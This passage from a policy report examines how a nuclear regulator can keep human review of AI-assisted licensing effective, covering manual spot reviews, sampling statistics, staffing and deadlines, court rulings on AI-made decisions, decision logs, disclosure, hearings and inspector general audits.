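Staff can keep their skills by doing some reviews without AI. For example, a regulator could randomly choose 12 of the 120 technical areas in a power uprate and have specialists review them by hand. It would need to keep the older search tools and procedures in working order.

Evidence that such practice preserves a reviewer's skill is indirect. Stein mentions the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The plane's speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not carry out the manual recovery needed. He warns against blaming the crash on automation bias alone. The comparison with reviewers is also imperfect, because a rusty reviewer has days to relearn a method, while that crew had minutes. It still supports the idea that people need to practice what they must do when automation fails.

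Manual reviews also let staff measure how much AI helps, which may justify the effort sooner. Because the areas for manual review are chosen at random, staff can compare them with the areas reviewed using AI by the hours spent and problems found in each. The NRC could use the results to support, or correct, its claim that AI is cutting months from reviews.

### Traceability and personal responsibility

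Traceability, the ability to follow each statement back to the passage, data or calculation that supports it, makes checking faster. If the summary's 400 °C links to the line in the circulator chapter, a specialist can see in a minute that the temperature applies to a fan. Traceability also lets staff find every statement, across many reviews, that is based on the same misread table.

But a reviewer has to open the link, and the experiment with explanations is a reason not to assume that people use such aids well. An agency can log which links reviewers open, though the log can't show whether they read the page. Traceability also does little to reveal a problem the tool failed to report, because there is no statement to trace. Catching those omissions requires links from each legal requirement to the part of the application that meets it, so that reviewers can see which requirements have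 no link.

Naming one person responsible for each finding takes the fewest resources. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while following a required procedure helped less. Signing a 300-page evaluation is more like following a procedure than being personally accountable. The regulator can strengthen accountability by putting a name beside each important finding and having that person explain it to colleagues without looking at the AI text.

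Making reviewers personally responsible can also backfire. A reviewer who is answerable for a finding but has no time to check it may protect themselves by sending the applicant unnecessary questions, or by never disagreeing with the tool on the record. Stein warns that formal rules will not be enough if reviewers who challenge an AI finding suffer for the delay. Legal responsibility for a wrong decision is a separate matter, because the person best placed to catch an error is not always the one legally responsible for it.

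### What a spot check misses

A regulator that can't check everything will be tempted to check a random sample. Suppose 2 percent of the statements in an AI-drafted document are wrong and a reviewer checks 100 of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no errors at all is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

About one in eight such checks would therefore miss every error and pass the document. The table gives this probability for other sample sizes and error rates.

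| Statements checked | 5% wrong | 2% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 61% |
| 300 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 22% |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only 80 percent of errors, the chance of finding none in 100 statements at a 2 percent error rate rises from 13 to 20 percent.

Correcting the errors found in a sample does not make the rest of the document safe either. If 40 of a document's 2,000 statements are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain two of them on average. A reviewer who corrects those two leaves 38 in the document. If only one of the 40 matters to safety, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it.

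Checking a random sample of statements helps a reviewer estimate the error rate and decide whether to reject a draft, but it could easily miss a single important error. To find such an error, the reviewer should list the statements that support the safety finding and check every one. If 50 of the draft's 2,000 statements support the finding, checking those and a random 100 of the others takes 75 hours, at half an hour each. Checking all 2,000 would take 1,000 hours, about six months of one person's work.

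### Whether NRC reviewers have the time and skill

All of these practices need experienced staff, and the NRC has lost many of them. *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. According to figures from the report quoted in Freedom Bunker's opinion article *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), the workforce fell 16 percent, from 2,957 to 2,477. About 740 people left and 270 joined.

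The NRC recorded 175 departures and only 12 hires in the second half of fiscal year 2025. Hires again outnumbered departures by spring 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, but headcount is a poor measure of the ability to catch a subtle error. Commissioner Bradley Crowell expected "interns and fellows" to replace the senior experts who had left, according to FedScoop. The agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 is roughly 8 percent below the 2026 level, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

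According to Freedom Bunker, GAO wrote that despite the staff losses, most stakeholders and NRC officials were "not concerned about NRC's ability to ensure safety or the timely review of applications." The officials' view deserves weight because they know the work well, but they also have an interest in the answer, and a reviewer who has missed an error usually doesn't know it. GAO reported in its own summary that the losses have increased concerns about workforce stability. According to the Freedom Bunker article, GAO also considered it too soon to assess whether the NRC's new efficiencies make up for the lost staff.

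The NRC has repeatedly delayed a planning tool meant to identify its critical staffing needs, and now expects to finish it in the last three months of 2026. A 2024 law gave the agency new powers to hire directly, raise pay and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the bonuses, paying 18 employees a total of $335,000. Earlier that month, GAO (2026) reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations GAO had identified in May 2025, and again listed the licensing of advanced reactors as an area needing attention.

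The deadlines leave reviewers less time for extra checks. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, calls for a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) points out that reviewers also have to learn new requirements while they work, because the order is leading to dozens of rule changes.

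In September 2026, the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after a 14-month review that finished four months ahead of schedule. Freedom Bunker cites the approval as evidence that the smaller agency is doing better. The pace is impressive, but it does not show whether the review missed any errors. On a similar application, the NRC could use a few weeks of the time saved for separate second reviews of the most important findings.

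The 12-month reviews may be harder to protect. If a specialist begins to doubt an AI-assisted finding in the eleventh month and a proper check would take six weeks, the specialist must either miss the deadline or accept the finding. A regulator can avoid this by scheduling checks of its most important findings for the first half of the review and, if the law allows, by letting a named manager extend the deadline for a documented safety doubt.

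### Unaided reviewers also make mistakes

Supporters of AI can fairly object that people also miss errors without it. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors working alone were right only 47 percent of the time for one group of patients. Doctors in training misread 43 percent of heart traces even without misleading advice. A tool that sometimes points out the cable room is an improvement if a tired reviewer would have missed it anyway.

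As the objection says, a tool does not have to be perfect. The relevant comparison is between a reviewer working alone and a reviewer using the tool on the same documents, and the planted errors and manual reviews would provide it. Current evidence does not show which would perform better at the NRC.

Even if a tool makes errors only as often as human reviewers do, it may misread the same type of table in every application it handles, while different reviewers tend to make somewhat different mistakes. If ten reviewers each have a 5 percent chance of misreading a table and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it wrong is negligible. If all ten rely on one tool with the same error rate, that chance could be close to 5 percent. But once someone discovers the tool's mistake, its developers can correct it for everyone, which is much harder to do with ten people's habits.

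### When human oversight protects a poor tool

Critics' deeper objection is that promising human review can make a bad tool acceptable without making it any better. An agency that would never let a program with a 10 percent miss rate decide on its own may approve it "with a human in the loop". The reviewer then has the almost impossible job of catching rare errors in fluent text on a deadline, and is blamed for missing one. The Patriot operators were in roughly this position. The agency also has less reason to improve the tool or drop it, because a safeguard already exists on paper.

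The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* proposes keeping AI out of nuclear permitting altogether, arguing that generative AI makes mistakes more likely and that even tiny errors can compromise safety. A ban would prevent automation bias, but it would also rule out uses in which someone reads the source anyway, such as finding two chapters that assume different power levels. The proposal also assumes that unaided review is safer, which is no better established than the opposite.

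Stein partly agrees with the criticism. He thinks a person's signature on a tool's output does not prove that anyone really reviewed it. He proposes redesigning the work so that people have the skill, authority and independence to find errors. But an agency can adopt on paper every practice he recommends and still have reviewers who miss most of the tool's errors.

The criticism is much weaker if the agency has to prove that its human review works before counting it as a safeguard. The agency would set a minimum detection rate for planted errors in advance and give the results to people outside the team that runs the tool. Suppose the minimum is 80 percent and reviewers find 14 of 40 planted errors, or 35 percent. The agency could retrain them, give them more time and test them again with new errors. If they then find 18 of 40, it should withdraw the tool from that task.

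## Responsibility, records and outside checks

When a license contains a wrong limit, people usually ask who signed it. If the review used AI, it is just as important to ask who can explain the reasoning and who has to correct the mistake, since these may be different people or organizations.

### Who signs, who explains and who corrects

In the example of the gas-cooled reactor, the license gave the limit for returning helium as 400 °C instead of 370 °C. Suppose a senior manager signed the safety evaluation. The vessel specialist could explain why the steel is safe at 370 °C, but nobody could justify the 400 °C limit, because a tool had taken it from the wrong chapter. Once someone finds the error, the regulator has to amend the license and the licensee has to reset the automatic shutdown. The tool's developers may have to fix the software, but they can't change the license or the plant.

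Officials can validly sign a review even if nobody has examined its reasoning. Suppose a language model drafts the section on the vessel, and the specialist changes a few words and approves it. A branch chief approves it because the specialist did, and the manager signs because the form shows both approvals. Managers relied on specialists long before AI, since nobody can redo every specialist's work. But a specialist who wrote the section unaided had to work through the reasoning at least far enough to write it. When a model writes the draft, the section can be approved without anyone having done that work.

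Some plans would give officials little time to review AI output. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group set up under President Trump, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. Its plan gave a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. It is unclear what became of the plan, but an official who approved a proposal after 12 minutes would have been responsible for a decision they probably couldn't explain.

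The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, warned of this risk in *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It said that staff who rely on a tool by reflex may in practice transfer their discretion to the tool's designer. It advised agencies to make sure that the appropriate officials have both the knowledge and the power to be accountable. In the helium example, the manager has the power and the specialist has the knowledge, so the regulator should name both beside the finding.

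### The duty to give reasons in US law

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of a problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy organization Governing for Impact, point out that language models are prone to similar errors. An unanalyzed fire is an ignored aspect of the problem, and a finding of 400 °C contradicts the evidence in the vessel chapter.

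When an agency relies on a mathematical model, it must explain the model's assumptions and method and defend them if challenged. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model to write regulations should likewise explain how it chose the model, wrote the prompts and checked the results. An agency that had run an acceptance test with seeded defects would already have much of that explanation. Ascher and Lewis focus mainly on regulations, but courts also apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to licenses.

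A court may still have trouble finding a technical error. Judges normally work from the administrative record, the material the agency had when it made its decision. The agency compiles this record and usually leaves out internal drafts, so an AI summary that shaped a finding may never reach the judge. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court also told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise.

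The law lets officials delegate much of the reading. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the person who decides must consider the evidence, but that assistants may sift and analyze it first. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not normally question an official about how they reached a decision. These rulings make it hard to prove that an official signed a decision without reasoning about it.

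Delegation has limits, however. According to Ascher and Lewis, a federal appeals court has warned that an official who relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider public comments on a proposed rule. The court was not discussing licenses or AI, but an AI summary that omits a crucial condition could be just as skewed.

### A court ruling on decisions made with ChatGPT

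The most informative US ruling so far is about grants. In April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. A federal judge in New York ruled the terminations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

DOGE staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. A former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined the term in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, the Miami Herald reported. The government argued that the chatbot had only provided context. The judge rejected this defense because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that she held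 the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

McMahon ruled against the government on free speech and equal protection grounds, and also because DOGE officials had made the decisions without authority from Congress. The law gives the endowment's chair the power to award grants, with advice from a council. Chairs had accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time, but that reliance followed the procedure Congress had set. By the same reasoning, a safety regulator can rely heavily on its own specialists, but it would be in legal trouble if people without the legal authority to make the decision were really the ones making it.

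The ruling is a weaker guide to cases where the only fault is a technical mistake by AI. The plaintiffs also argued that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, but the judge does not list this among the three grounds for her decision. The court also had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that revealed the exchange with ChatGPT, while a court reviewing a reactor license would normally have only the record the agency compiled.

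No US court appears to have decided whether a safety license is unlawful because reviewers relied on AI, or how much human review the law requires. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) describes similar open questions about AI in rulemaking, and notes that earlier automated systems had already caused problems in several states and at the Department of Homeland Security. An essay on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, points out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not forbid agencies from using computational tools. A court is therefore more likely to examine how people used AI's output than whether they used AI at all.

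Official guidance may come from a project of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the project, which covers how agencies make first decisions on applications, including those for licenses, and how they should use AI in this work. It is limited to programs that offer a later hearing before an agency judge. ACUS intends to study agencies such as the Social Security Administration and the patent office, so any recommendations may need adapting for safety regulators.

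### When an automated letter was not a decision

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows another way for the law to deal with a computer error. An official entered information into software that generated a letter to a taxpayer. The letter appeared to say that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

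The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter was not a decision to cancel the interest. The majority said a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and no official had gone through one. The dissenting judge thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation. The case concerned a template letter and a tax statute, so it does not settle how an Australian court would treat a license that staff had drafted with a language model.

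In the US case, the government could not disown the output of a tool it had adopted, but in the Australian case, the tax office was not bound by its own letter. If a safety regulator could likewise disown an AI-drafted approval, a company that had spent years building a plant might find that it had never had a valid license. The regulator would also have less reason to check the draft.

A legislature can remove uncertainty about who is legally responsible for a computer program's decision. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act, which covers medicines and medical devices, lets the head of the health department arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own. This provision does not establish who can explain a decision.

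### A decision log that others can use

A decision log records how staff used AI to reach a particular finding. A useful entry lets someone who was not there reconstruct what the tool received, what it produced and why the reviewer accepted or changed the result. In the invented entry below, the vessel specialist caught the wrong helium limit, and the applicant then asked for a higher one.

| Field | Entry |
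|---|---|
| Finding | Highest safe temperature of helium returning to the reactor vessel |
| Tool and version | Review assistant 2.4; language model of 3 March; standing instructions, version 11 |
| Prompt | "State the safety limit for returning helium and cite the page." |
| Documents supplied | Application, revision 2, all chapters; the search passed pages 6-31 and 6-32 to the model |
| Output | "The safety limit is 400 °C (page 6-31)." |
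| Reviewer's finding before seeing the output | 370 °C, from the vessel analysis on page 4-58 |
| Change and reason | Replaced 400 with 370. Page 6-31 gives the circulator's operating range, which does not protect the vessel |
| Dispute | The applicant wants 385 °C and cites new tests of the steel. The tests lasted 1,000 hours, but the vessel has to last 40 years. The limit stays at 370 °C unless the applicant supplies longer tests |
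| Accountable people | A. Rivera, vessel specialist, explains the finding; B. Chen, branch chief, approves it and can order a correction |
| Follow-up | Developers to investigate the search; staff to check other limits found with version 2.4 |

The list of passages shows what caused the error. The tool had access to the whole application, but its search passed only two pages about the circulator to the model. If the log had recorded only "application, revision 2", the developers might have thought that the model had received the vessel chapter and misinterpreted it, and they might have spent weeks fixing the wrong part.

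The log should contain the full output because staff may not be able to reproduce it later. The reasons should be the reviewer's own. The essay on Notice & Comment warns that staff may be unable to confirm that a model's justification reflects how it reached its answer.

Software can fill in the version, prompt, documents and output, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board already logs inputs and outputs. The reviewer has to write the rest. If that takes ten minutes per finding, the reviewer will spend a little over eight hours writing records for a review with 50 important findings. Recording every routine search in the same detail would take much longer, and reviewers would probably start writing "checked" in every field.

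A log does not prevent mistakes. If the specialist had wrongly accepted 400 °C, the log entry would still have contained a real page number, a plausible reason and two names. However, it would have helped staff trace the error in a look-back review.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing every log entry in full could reveal an applicant's trade secrets or details of a plant's security, because prompts and passages can contain them. Reviewers may also stop writing down doubts if they expect the applicant's lawyers to read them. US freedom of information law protects many internal drafts so that officials can advise one another frankly.

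The need to protect frank staff opinions is a weaker reason to withhold text written by a model, but the prompt and the reviewer's edits can still reveal what staff were thinking. A reasonable compromise is to publish the AI output that the regulator adopts in a final finding, after removing confidential material, and keep the reviewer's working notes private.

How much an agency should disclose also depends on the task. ACUS suggested in 2020 that agencies may need to be more open about AI when they decide individual cases than when they enforce the law, because companies could learn to evade an enforcement tool. For a safety regulator, this is mainly a reason to be open about licensing tools.

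ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) recommends that when an agency notifies a company of an inspection or other enforcement step, it say whether an algorithmic tool gave it a meaningful basis for acting, where the law permits. The agency should also list such tools on its website, describe their data and give people a way to complain. These recommendations are not binding, but they would help a company wrongly singled out because of its score, since it can't dispute a tool it doesn't know about.

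The NRC's public inventory is too general to do this. In its 2024 compliance plan, the NRC said it could leave out a use because of a confidentiality agreement, sensitive information or "mission risk". The last category covers any use whose disclosure could harm the agency's mission, employees or customers, or the public, which is broad enough to include a tool that is merely embarrassing. The plan, which predates the current White House rules, called for the inventory, including past exclusions, to be reviewed twice a year.

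Vendor secrecy is a separate problem. Private contractors build many of the models that agencies use, so the government is unlikely to know fully how they were trained, according to another essay on Notice & Comment. ACUS advised agencies not to contract for a proprietary system unless people inside and outside the agency will have adequate access to information about it. A regulator can provide some of this information without the vendor's secrets by publishing its own test results. Those results can't establish whether the model was trained on the test documents, so the contract should require the vendor to disclose that.

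For licensing, the regulator could briefly state in each published safety evaluation which AI tool and version it used, what tasks the tool did and its latest test result. Auditors could see the full log, as could a court under a confidentiality order. An applicant could see the entries that concern its own application. These arrangements would reveal little that a competitor could use, and outsiders would know which findings to examine.

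### Moving the mandatory hearing to the start

Since 1957, the Atomic Energy Act has required a hearing on every application for a construction permit for a nuclear power reactor, even if nobody objects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally held this hearing after its staff had finished their review, to confirm that the review was sufficient. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), which took effect on 8 June, moved the hearing to about 30 days after the agency dockets a complete application (formally accepts it for review).

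The Commission also handed the hearing to its staff. A facilitator runs a public meeting, usually near the proposed site, with at least one senior executive present. The staff and the applicant share up to an hour for presentations. Members of the public then have up to three hours to comment, with five minutes each, enough for 36 speakers. They can send written comments for another two weeks. The NRC says the policy applies immediately to applications already under review.

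The change removes a formal check on the staff's finished work. The new hearing takes place before the safety evaluation exists, so nobody can ask there who worked out a particular limit or whether a model wrote the finding. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), also objects that the new hearing produces no findings or binding outcomes, and that the NRC took no public comment on the policy.

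The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives several reasons for the change. The law does not specify when the hearing must take place or require it to check the staff's review. Congress added the requirement when one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but it separated those jobs in 1974. The industry is now mature, with 94 operating power reactors, and the public can read most licensing documents online. The old hearing gave the public no chance to speak and took up time that staff need to meet strict deadlines. The NRC also argues that the staff already consult the Commission and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on significant new issues, so another formal check is "simply unnecessary".

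The public does benefit, because a neighbor who knows that a road near the site floods can now tell reviewers before they start. The argument based on the industry's maturity is weaker for new designs, because all 94 existing reactors are cooled by ordinary water. The argument based on the advisory committee is also somewhat weaker, because the NRC is narrowing the committee's reviews.

It is hard to know how many errors the old hearing would have caught. The Commission had already reduced it to an exchange of written documents, and five commissioners could not have repeated the analysis. But the staff had to defend their finished review to people who had not written it, which could have exposed a finding that no specialist could explain.

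Opponents of a project can still request a contested hearing, a formal legal challenge on specific issues, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed changes in March 2026 to speed these hearings up. A contested hearing does not replace the old check, because somebody has to bring the challenge and, under long-standing NRC practice, a safety challenge must concern the application, not the quality of the staff's review. If the application correctly gives a temperature of 370 °C and the staff's evaluation wrongly gives 400 °C, there may be nothing in the application to contest.

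Congress may abolish the mandatory hearing. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican have introduced a bill to do so. Meanwhile, people at the early hearings can ask which parts of the review will use AI and how the NRC has tested the tools. Staff should answer during the hearing if they can, or otherwise in the published summary.

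### Auditors and the inspector general's budget

Applicants, advisory committees and the public mostly see individual cases, so few of them can find out whether a tool makes the same mistake in 40 reviews, but an auditor with access to the logs could. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, which is independent of the agency's management, is a natural choice for this job.

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General has audited technical work before. Its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program*, published in June 2026, covers inspections at operating plants. The office had already named planning for AI, and assessing its impact, as part of one of the NRC's top management challenges for fiscal year 2026.

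No published audit appears to have tested how accurate the NRC's AI tools are or how reviewers use their output. The nearest example is from the Department of Energy, whose inspector general warned in December 2025 that the department lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI, MeriTalk reported. That finding concerns management and does not measure any tool's errors. The Government Accountability Office could also examine AI at the NRC.

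The inspector general's independence may need protection. The NRC's 2024 plan includes the inspector general's office on the board that governs the agency's AI. Attending would help auditors learn about new tools early, but if they also helped approve a tool, they would later be auditing their own decision. They should therefore attend only as observers.

A lack of money may be a bigger obstacle. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut the inspector general's funds by 24.2 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for the NRC as a whole, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) issued 13 audit and evaluation reports on the two nuclear agencies in the six months to September 2025. If its output fell in proportion to the cut, it would issue about ten. It could easily drop a new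 kind of audit that needs people who understand both AI and reactors.

It is not clear whether Congress has accepted the cut. In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee passed a bill with $892.3 million for the NRC, according to Rorie (2026) in *House Appropriations Committee passes energy and water bill*. That is about 8 percent below the committee's figure of $971.5 million for fiscal year 2026, and close to the White House's figure for the whole agency. The total does not show how much the inspector general would get, and the committee's bill is not the final law.

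A small first audit could have two specialists take a random sample of 60 AI-assisted findings from completed reviews, check the sources and ask the accountable person to explain each finding. If each specialist spent three hours on each finding, the audit would take 360 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time. If they found no serious errors, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 such findings had a serious error they could recognize. If the NRC has not kept the prompts and outputs, the auditors could still check the findings against the sources, but they could not determine which errors came from the tool.
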